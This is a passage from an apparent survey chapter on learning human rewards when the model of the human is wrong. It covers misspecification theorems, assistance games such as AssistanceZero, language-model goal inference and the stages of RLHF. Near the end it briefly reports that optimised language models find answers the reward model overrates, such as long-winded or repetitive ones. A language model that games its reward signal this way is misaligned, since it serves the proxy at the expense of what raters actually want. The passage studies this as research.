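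The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong choice set usually left the robot's best plan unchanged. A minority of runs account for the average regret. In class B3, one run with a regret of 24.7 makes up half of the total for all 24 runs, so another set of runs could easily have produced a different average. But the largest regret in either of the adjacent classes, A3 and B2, was 1.6.

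### How the robot learns the opposite

Class B3 is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. This can't happen in class A3, where she chooses the best option of all. In class B2, the robot's set includes everything she turned down, so it contains something worse than her choice as long as her options weren't all equally good.

Suppose a woman who dislikes lava chooses a route with five squares of lava over one with six. The robot considers weights of −1, 0 and +1 on lava, with equal priors and β = 1.

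| Lava squares on the routes the robot imagines | She dislikes lava | She doesn't care | She likes lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 (correct) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1, 3, 5 and 6 (class B2) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1, 3 and 5 (class B3) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

In the bottom row, she seems to have picked the route with the most lava on purpose. Ten such demonstrations give odds of 14,000 to 1 that she likes lava rather than not caring about it. If the robot also imagines the route with six squares, those odds fall to 1.4 to 1. It still almost rules out the truth, but has no strong reason to seek out lava. The robot made a similar mistake in one B3 case from the gridworlds, where it concluded that a person who wanted a short route with little lava was trying to maximise both length and lava.

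Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that real people might have. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" can also mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that she had also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. She demonstrated a long route through some lava because it was the best one she had considered. The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for its class, B2.

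The shopper is also in class B2 if the plain peanuts are the better buy. But she has only one option, so the robot's set contains nothing worse than her choice, and the robot still learns the opposite of the truth.

### Errors that cancel on average

If we swap the two choice sets in an A1 case, we get an A2 case with exactly the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if the person gives the same feedback with either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped.

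The proof compares two robots that see the same feedback c. V(X, c) is the true reward a robot earns after interpreting c with choice set X. If the right set is X and the robot wrongly uses Y, its regret is V(X, c) − V(Y, c). If the right set is Y and the robot uses X, its regret is V(Y, c) − V(X, c), the same number with the opposite sign. Since both cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

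That average covers many robots with different errors, but an individual robot has only one of those errors, so nothing offsets its regret. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. The case for avoiding B3 is strong, but the benefit of A2 is much less certain, because an average of −0.04 over 24 runs with a standard deviation of 0.49 is indistinguishable from zero.

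### Which errors a human model tolerates

A human model can fail in ways other than having the wrong choice set. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors, of any kind, the standard models tolerate.

Let f be the human model that the robot assumes and g the real one. Each turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the robot knows the person's policy g(R\*) and settles on a reward R̂ that explains it, so f(R̂) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to g if R̂ is always equivalent to the true reward R\*. The definition has three further conditions:

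- If f were correct, the robot would learn a reward equivalent to the true one.
- The person never follows a policy that is impossible under f.
- The two models really do differ.

Rewards can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a strong sense, if they rank all policies in the same order.

Their central result is that, if f meets the first of these conditions, it is robust to a different model g if and only if

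g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person must act exactly as the assumed model predicts for some reward that is as good as her own.

To prove this, first suppose she does act this way. The robot sees the policy f(t(R\*)) and finds a reward R̂ for which f gives the same policy. By the first condition, R̂ is equivalent to t(R\*), and therefore to R\*. Conversely, suppose f is robust to g. Every policy she might follow is possible under f, so for each R we can choose a reward t(R) that satisfies f(t(R)) = g(R). A robot that sees this policy might learn t(R), and because f is robust to g, t(R) must be equivalent to R.

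Skalse and Abate then apply this to the three most common human models. The third is the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which the person balances getting reward against keeping her actions random.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weak standard | Errors tolerated under the strong standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
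| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The difference between the two standards can matter a great deal. Suppose someone chooses among three dishes worth 10, 9 and 0 to her. She takes the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, so her choice probabilities are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that the other two dishes are equally good and that the best is worth 3.3 more than either. It therefore serves the best dish when it is available, but otherwise picks at random between the dish worth 9 and the one worth 0.

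### A loan, a bet and a cup of tea

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor γ or in the transition function. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ or transition function to lead to a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that this expectation fails in the worst case.

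Suppose a person can borrow 900 now and repay 1,000 a year later. If her yearly discount factor is 0.90, the repayment counts as 900 today, so she is indifferent to the loan. A robot that assumes 0.91 counts the repayment as 910. It sees that she is indifferent and infers that something else about the loan is worth 10 to her. If she borrows 90,000 and repays 100,000, the same error of 0.01 in the discount factor causes an error of 1,000 in the inferred reward. If nothing else she cares about is worth more than 1 or 2, this error is far larger than any other part of her reward.

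A loan like this is potential shaping, with a bonus for entering a state of debt and a penalty for leaving it. Shaping can be arbitrarily large without affecting her behaviour, so an arbitrarily small error in γ can produce a large error in the learned reward. To measure this error, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, then scale what is left to length 1. An error of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they are exactly opposed. Their theorem shows that, for any two different discount factors, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the true reward and the learned one.

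The theorem about transition functions works the same way, with bets in place of loans. A bet that wins 9,000 with a probability of 0.10 and otherwise loses 1,000 is worth nothing on average. At a probability of 0.11 it is worth 100. So a small mistake about the odds can make the robot misjudge a bet by any amount, if the bet is large enough.

In a third theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that for any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a small error in the policy can make the robot infer a very different reward. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 0.01 more to someone than a cup of coffee. With β = 1, she chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If she instead chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time, perhaps because the coffee button is slightly easier to reach, the robot infers that she prefers coffee. The two rewards are exactly opposed, so the distance between them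 is 1. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't fix this, because a reward can consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out over time, with only 0.01 left for tea.

A designer could exclude such rewards from the hypothesis space. If only one transition can carry a reward, for instance, the discount factor γ no longer affects which policies are optimal. But protecting the robot against a wrong human model in this way makes it easier to leave out the true reward. The designer also can't realistically get γ exactly right, because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

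### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true weights θ\* and the learned weights θ̃.

Hong and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the learned reward. In a task with continuous actions, they can take any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence between the model and the person, however small, and construct a hypothetical person who stays within the limit and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the learned weights is still more than half the largest possible. The construction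 adds a narrow spike of probability at exactly the actions in the data. In their example, the spike multiplies the probability of those actions by a billion, but it is so narrow that it barely changes the overall distribution. They think such people are unlikely to exist, since a driver of this kind would strongly prefer one exact steering angle to another that is almost identical.

Their positive theorem rules out such spikes. It assumes that the data identify a single true reward and that both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, this means that if a higher weight makes an action less attractive, an even higher weight can't make it attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Then, on average over data sets,

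E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[ D(real policy ‖ assumed policy) ],

where both policies are those for the true weights θ\*, and c is the smallest curvature of the log-probabilities anywhere in the hypothesis space. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

The constant 2/c can be large. In a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If the hypothesis space includes rewards under which the human chooses the better option 99 per cent of the time, 2/c is at least 200. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their bound is 8.9 nats, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

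The experiments are more encouraging than the constants, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the learned reward in all the simulated tests. In three small gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the thrust or had not finished learning to fly. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the game, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the learned reward shrank as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human policy.

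But in each test the unknown reward was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With only one unknown number, a change in one part of the reward can't be offset by a change in another. The tests therefore support the theorem under its own assumptions, but they don't show what happens when many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

This largely explains why the two groups reach different conclusions. Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward is unique and that its size is bounded, while the 2024 theorems cover hypothesis spaces that include potential shaping of any size. The groups also measure error differently. In the tea example, the squared distance is 0.0004, while the measure that Skalse and Abate use gives the mistake the highest possible value. If the robot only chooses between one cup of tea and one of coffee, the mistake reduces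 the reward by 0.01, and the squared distance better reflects the harm. Skalse and Abate object that in general the squared distance can be tiny between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that the true reward is rarely unique in practice and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

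A result from November 2026 falls between these two positions. In the work on choosing environments for demonstrations, Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to demonstrators who don't fit the assumed model. The regret of the learned reward is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second is the demonstrator's own regret, meaning how much they lose by their own standards compared with someone who follows the model perfectly. No number of demonstrations removes it. If the only error is in the assumed β, the second term grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20 per cent error can cost four times as much as a 10 per cent one. (Skalse and Abate count a wrong β as harmless because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Villin and colleagues also score how random the policy is, so for them it has a cost.)

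Their proof assumes that the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. The theorem with t has nearly the same condition, but it requires the two rewards to be equivalent, not just close. The nearby reward must also be the same in every environment. Someone who always underestimates how slippery the floor is will generally not meet this requirement, because explaining her mistakes would require different substitute rewards in a house with tiles and a house with carpets.

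### Values or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that a learner can't determine both the reward and the human model from behaviour alone, so it can't correct a wrong human model just by learning it from the same data. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that infers both from a single stream of data, with a preference for simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions available.

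The shopper who buys the flashy peanuts shows why. Her behaviour fits several pairs of a reward and a human model:

- She likes the flashy pack and chooses well.
- She likes the plain pack and doesn't notice it.
- She hates the flashy pack and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing and buys flashy packs out of habit.

All four predict the same purchases in every shop if we define the habit or the blind spot appropriately. In general, for any behaviour and any reward, some model of the human produces that behaviour from that reward, such as a model that ignores the reward entirely.

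A preference for short descriptions doesn't rule out the third and fourth explanations, though most people would reject them as far-fetched. Suppose we write each explanation as a computer program. The true one has to contain everything the person wants and all the ways in which she goes wrong. Since it reproduces her behaviour, it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The fourth explanation is that shortest program plus a line setting the reward to zero, so it is about as simple as the true one, or simpler. The third explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one in front of the reward and one in the rule that maximises it.

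This also limits what we can conclude from Hong and colleagues' bound. The bound implies that a better human model yields a better inferred reward, but it measures the model's quality at the true reward, which nobody observes. A model that predicts purchases perfectly may still be bad by this measure.

To choose between the explanations, the robot needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, for example that people usually know what is good for them, or that they tend to overlook plain packaging. Correct assumptions can help a great deal. Hong and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a robot that knows which kind of irrationality someone has can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks, but found this difficult without prior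 knowledge.

### People who are still learning

One assumption of this kind is that people become better at getting what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* to study someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

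They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, which means the average reward she loses per choice, compared with always taking the best option, tends to zero. The observer can then learn what she likes best by assuming it is whatever she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, this rule loses at most 1 more in total than she does. But the observer can't be sure of learning anything else about her preferences. If she watches a thriller every night from the start, she may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all genres equally. She is a no-regret learner in both cases, so the error in any guess about the other genres may never shrink.

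Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that her estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The observer counts how often she chooses each option and takes the logarithms of the counts. If β = 1 and she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, the observer infers that thrillers are worth about 0.7 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.1 more than documentaries. The choices she made before she knew her own taste distort these estimates, but the distortion fades as she makes more choices. If she learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error over T choices shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The error bound is worse if she hardly ever chooses some options.

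This partly answers the impossibility result. It lets a robot learn from someone whose early choices are poor, without a detailed model of her mistakes, because the mistakes go away. But to infer reward from her behaviour, the robot still has to assume that she ends up Boltzmann-rational. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption, since it requires her to end up with perfect estimates of the rewards. The method wouldn't help with a shopper who never notices the plain pack.

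In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), Petriconi, Menet and Vernade instead try to recover what a learner currently believes her options are worth, which may differ from their true value. They argue that without other information, an observer can learn nothing else about the rewards from her actions. In their example, someone sees which slot machines a friend plays, but not what the machines pay out, and tries to infer how much the friend expects from each.

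The method assumes that the friend still tries machines that seem worse, and does so more often when less certain about them. In the simplest version, the probability of playing machine a is

qₐ = v( (μₐ − κ) / σₐ ),

where μₐ is the expected payout, σₐ is the friend's uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The uncertainty depends only on how often the friend has played each machine and on the initial assumptions, so the observer can calculate it. With an estimate of each qₐ, the observer can solve for μₐ up to the constant κ, which cancels when comparing two machines.

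This works only while the friend is still exploring. Suppose there are two machines, each with σ = 1, and v is the normal distribution function. If the friend plays them 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the expected payouts differ by 1.05, and misjudging the probabilities by 0.0005 changes the estimated difference by only 0.003. If the friend plays one of them 99.9 per cent of the time, the same mistake changes the estimated difference by about 0.24. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which both the machine being played and the friend's eventual favourite have a reasonable chance of being chosen.

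A person who is still learning can thus reveal something that a person with fixed habits cannot. If the shopper starts buying the plain peanuts one day, the change is evidence that she used to overlook them. But the robot can conclude this only if it assumes, as both papers do, that what she wants has stayed the same.

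## Very large and open-ended hypothesis spaces

If a robot fails because its hypothesis space lacks the true reward, the obvious remedy is a bigger space. Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this, since extra features did much less harm than missing ones. But most examples so far have involved a handful of candidate rewards, and until recently assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer.

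### A house the assistant can't see

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each goal is a plan that specifies the block type at every location. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each block either of them places or breaks correctly and −1 for each mistake.

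Nobody can store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, so the assistant's neural network outputs ten probabilities for each location, or 11,000 in all. These are enough to calculate an action's expected reward, because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each location. If the network gives an empty location a 70 per cent chance of being stone in the finished house and a 30 per cent chance of staying empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

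These probabilities don't capture how the locations depend on one another. If half of all houses have stone walls and half have wooden ones, the network gives stone a probability of 50 per cent at every location along the wall. Drawing each block separately from these probabilities would mix stone and wood in most walls. The dependence shows only when the network updates its predictions. Its input includes the history of both players' actions, so after the person places one stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

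The network never applies Bayes' rule. It learns to predict plans from examples, in repeated rounds:

1. The program draws a house from a training set. A simulated person, who can see the plan, starts building.
2. The assistant chooses each action by tree search. It imagines an action, draws a likely human response from its own predictions, scores the result by the average reward under its current belief, and looks further ahead from there.
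3. The program then adjusts the network to give higher probability to the blocks that were really in the plan and to the actions that the simulated person really took. It also trains the network to imitate the search and to predict the reward still to come.

This comes to about eight million time steps over 500 rounds. The training score for the plan is the log of the probability the network gave to the right blocks. A network gets the best average score if its probabilities match how often each block occurs in training games with the same history. A perfectly trained network would therefore output the posterior probabilities for each location, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated person as the human model.

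The assistant's inferences depend mostly on its prior. Singling out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely plans takes about 1,330 bits, which is 1,330 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers. If every arrangement of blocks were equally likely, the assistant could learn nothing about the next block from seeing one. It can help early only because its prior favors arrangements that look like houses, and most arrangements don't.

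### The simulated person and sixteen real ones

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. They recorded 18 games by five people and measured how well each model predicted the players' actions, using average log-loss (lower is better). A model trained to maximise reward with some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, scored 12.2 on people building alone. The best model trained to imitate the recordings scored 1.9, but its small errors built up and it worked too slowly, finishing 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for people. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with tree search, which scored 2.0 and finished 75 per cent.

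With this simulated person, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, a method also used early in chatbot training, built 3 per cent. In an earlier comparison with a different simulated person, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO built at most 7 per cent. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

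Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions whose order varied: alone, with the new assistant, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human player. The new assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place or break (p < 0.05). Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, the assistant built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped to remove the rest.

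### Houses but no bridges

The houses in the study were new to all the assistants but came from the same dataset as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the assistant on other kinds of structure, so their results show only that it generalises to new houses.

A bridge is in the hypothesis space because the network never gives any block a probability of exactly zero, so in principle enough evidence could overcome a low prior. Suppose one training house in 1,000 has no roof, and in each minute a person who doesn't want a roof is twice as likely to leave the top open as a person who does. It takes about ten minutes of an open top to reach even odds, and the assistant may start on a roof before then. The calculation also assumes that the network updates correctly on an open top. It could learn to do so from the few roofless houses in its training games, but those games included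 no bridges, and training doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for histories unlike the ones it covered.

Other preferences are outside the space because the reward depends only on which blocks end up where. None of the 10⁴⁰⁰ plans can represent a person's wish to build the roof herself or to have the assistant stay out of her way.

### Teaching the robot a feature

Another approach is to start with a small hypothesis space and enlarge it when it doesn't fit the person's input. In the work on pushing a robot arm, a low β̂ made the robot learn less from a push. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot instead asks the person to teach it a new feature when β̂ is below a set threshold.

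*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) introduced a type of lesson that a robot can request to learn a new feature. The person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", for example, she holds the arm over the laptop and then moves it away. The feature's value should fall along the path, so ten recorded positions give 45 pairwise comparisons. A neural network learns a function of the robot's raw state that agrees with these comparisons, and the robot adds this function to its list of features.

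Each of these paths isolates one feature, whereas an ordinary demonstration mixes everything the person cares about. Bobu and Tomlin found that their method needed less data than deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from the raw state without separate features, and that the learned reward generalised better. But the paths still take effort to record. For their 2022 paper, an expert recorded 20 paths for each of four features and 40 for each of two harder ones, to find out how many the robot needs. In a comparison with a simulated human, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gave the feature-learning method ten paths per missing feature and found that its own method, which maps states directly to rewards, did better whenever a feature was missing. Each group found its own method better, so it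 remains unclear whether learning features is better than skipping them.

Neither approach lets the robot learn about something it doesn't sense. If its raw state contains positions and joint angles but no sound, a person cannot teach it about a sleeping baby by guiding it. The robot also asks for a lesson only when β̂ is low, and misfits become harder to detect as the hypothesis space grows.

### What prior should a newcomer get?

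The lesson defines the new feature but not how much it matters. Bayes' rule can't supply a prior for a candidate added later, so someone has to choose one.

The prior given to a newly added reward sometimes hardly matters. In the example of the woman at the table, she cares only about distance from her body, but the robot has become confident that she cares about the laptop. After 100 choices, the robot learns a feature for distance from her body and adds the true reward to its list. If it recorded where she was sitting, it can score the new candidate on the old choices. The new candidate leads by 0.22 nats per choice, or about three billion to one in total. Even with a prior of one in a million, it leads by more than 3,000 to one.

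Now suppose her body and the laptop were on the same side in all 100 choices, and the bigger space also includes a laptop weight of 2. That candidate predicts her choices exactly as well as the true one, so the odds between them stay at the prior odds the designer chose. A bigger space often contains more candidates that fit the data equally well, and only more varied data can distinguish them.

The prior on a newly added hypothesis should also account for the alternatives that the robot could have added instead. Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses at random between two options, and the robot searches 1,000 irrelevant features for one that explains 100 of her choices. The best match will agree with about 66 of them, which favours it over pure chance by about 180 to 1. If each feature had a prior of one in 1,000, the odds would be about 5 to 1 against the best match. If the robot instead gave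 a high prior to whichever feature fit best, it would mistake her random choices for a preference.

### Always room for one more

Nonparametric priors don't fix the number of features in advance. The best-known one for features is the Indian buffet process, named after customers who choose dishes from a very long buffet. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version in which we can treat each demonstration as a customer and each feature as a dish. The first demonstration uses a random number of features, with average γ. Each later demonstration reuses each old feature with a probability that grows with how often earlier demonstrations used it, and may add new ones. In the simplest case, the k-th demonstration adds γ/k new features on average.

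With γ = 2, the robot expects about 6 features after 10 demonstrations, 10 after 100 and 15 after 1,000. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) explains that the number of features is always finite but has no upper limit. A new feature therefore has a prior probability from the start, which shrinks as unexplained demonstrations become less likely.

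The process determines how many new features to expect, but a separate distribution determines what they are, so a feature with zero probability under that distribution can never appear. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) makes this criticism of an earlier method that used the process for inverse reinforcement learning. That method selected from features the designer had supplied rather than learning new ones. The sampler by Katupilla and Lakshminath, which builds on work by Choi and Kim, has a similar limit. It can always add another kind of person, but that person's reward is still a weighted sum of the same 16 features.

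### Goals in words

Language models can propose new candidates that nobody listed in advance, which these priors cannot do. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about someone's taste in food. The model also estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and a program combined the estimates using Bayes' rule.

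In the test, someone looking for lunch at first sees only an open Chinese restaurant. They walk on until they see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then go back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o was given the same list of 20 hypotheses and asked for the probabilities directly, and it gave this one 1.2 per cent. So the improvement came from how the method weighed the hypotheses. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the combined method gave the same hypothesis only 0.3 per cent.

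In the main results, all 20 hypotheses had equal priors. This is simple, but it makes the prior depend on wording. If a model describes one preference in four ways and another in one, the first starts with four times the probability of the second.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let the list of candidate goals change during the conversation. In their "open-universe" assistance games, a shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest. One version ranks them by their win rate in pairwise comparisons. A set that is slightly more likely than each rival can win as often as one that is far more likely, so the win rate is not a posterior probability.

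They tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included four phrasings of the right answer, comparing candidates in pairs identified the right answer every time. When the model wrote ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that any was right, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and the other methods scored between 27 and 37. This suggests that the hard part is getting the right answer onto the list. In longer conversations about groceries, household robots and coding, at least one version of the method matched or beat systems without explicit goals, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The users were simulated, and language models did most of the scoring.

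*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses goals proposed by a language model to decide when to ask the user a question. The language model also scores how well each proposed goal fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates how a user with each goal would answer, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

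Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy prior may not be available. Their basic method scores intents only by how well they fit the conversation, so in effect every intent on the list gets the same prior, and an intent missing from the list gets a prior of zero until the model proposes it. Like the robots in the earlier examples, the assistant assigns no value to asking if one action suits every intent on its list.

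If a robot fetching coffee asks which cup to use, the person can reply, "The blue one, and keep quiet, the baby's asleep." A language model can turn the request for quiet into a new candidate reward. The person could not have conveyed that request by choosing between two proxy rewards.

### The price of a longer list

Exact inference is infeasible in spaces this large, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method finds the best policy or converges. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for repeated games with a finite set of preferences. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best joint policy. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of preferences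 can guarantee a better fraction. But with 10⁴⁰⁰ preferences, even one step for each would be impossible.

Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the set of possible goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses both a person's words and their actions, and did significantly better on open-ended goals than the dialogue method of Ma and colleagues. But its search tree can become prohibitively large when the goals are open-ended. *MindZero* (2026) points out that timing also matters, because an assistant that waits too long is no help, while one that commits too early to a wrong goal may incur a large penalty when it revises that goal. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the goal itself can change, since a person steering a robot may want to open the oven now and do something else a minute later.

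### When no utility function fits

These methods all assume that some reward function, or a list of goals that amounts to one, describes what the person wants at a given moment. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) disputes this. Assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If all of a robot's hypotheses are utility functions, it assigns zero prior probability to the possibility that none of them describes the person.

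The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose a woman can't rank a career in teaching against one in music, though she always prefers either job with an extra £1,000 to the same job without it. If the two careers were exactly equal to her, adding £1,000 to one would make her choose it, but she still picks each half the time.

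If both kinds of choice are equally common, the best-fitting Boltzmann model predicts that she takes the option with the money 75 per cent of the time in each. The real figures are 50 and 100 per cent. A defender could say that she has a utility function but makes more mistakes when the options are very different. Her choices alone can't rule that out, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

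The best reply is to enlarge the space again. The robot can represent her by a set of utility functions, one that puts teaching £5,000 ahead and another that puts music £5,000 ahead, and count one option as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This fits both kinds of choice. A robot that was unsure which function was hers would keep trying to find out, or would average the two, but a robot with the set as its hypothesis can conclude that there is nothing more to find out. Benavoli and colleagues also argue for allowing such incomplete preferences.

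Spizzirri considers a similar proposal and objects that it only postpones the problem. The system still has to act, so it must weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and asking every time doesn't scale. The objection is serious for Spizzirri's example of a system that moderates online content and must balance free expression against safety. It is much weaker for the woman choosing a career, since the robot should leave that decision to her anyway.

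The work of Ma and colleagues suggests another reply, which is to let goals change during a conversation. They cite psychological research showing that people construct their preferences as they go. Their framework helps with preferences that aren't fixed, but not with values that have no common measure. Its reward is the number of current goals satisfied, so avoiding dairy counts as much as getting the right brand of flour. Spizzirri would also say that regular updates only replace one fixed target with a newer one, though Spizzirri concedes that fixed targets are often good enough for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring.

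The experiments can't settle the dispute because they gave every user a definite goal, so no user had to work out what they wanted. The Minecraft players saw a transparent blueprint of their house, and the simulated users had a written profile or intent.

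## Uncertain rewards in language model training

Chatbot developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and train a neural network to predict the choices, rather than writing down a reward function or a list of goals. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became central to language model training with InstructGPT in 2022.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual three stages of the method. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

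The human model in the second stage is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other is chosen 73 per cent of the time. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change it.

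To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. That number can again be a weighted sum of features, but the network learns the features itself, and there are thousands of them (4,096 in LLaMA 7B). The hypothesis space is every reward the network can compute. This space is enormous, but under the Bradley-Terry model, no reward function can fit raters who usually prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, however large the network. A group of raters can have such cyclic preferences even if each of them is perfectly consistent.

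The last stage maximises the average score minus τ times the KL divergence of the new policy from the original model. The penalty keeps the new policy's answers close to the kind that raters compared. A simpler alternative, best-of-N, samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods also find answers that the reward model overrates, such as the repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated ones that Liu and colleagues mention. A reward model can predict new comparisons accurately and still overrate such answers, because the optimised model produces answers that were rare or absent in the data.

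### Several reward models instead of one

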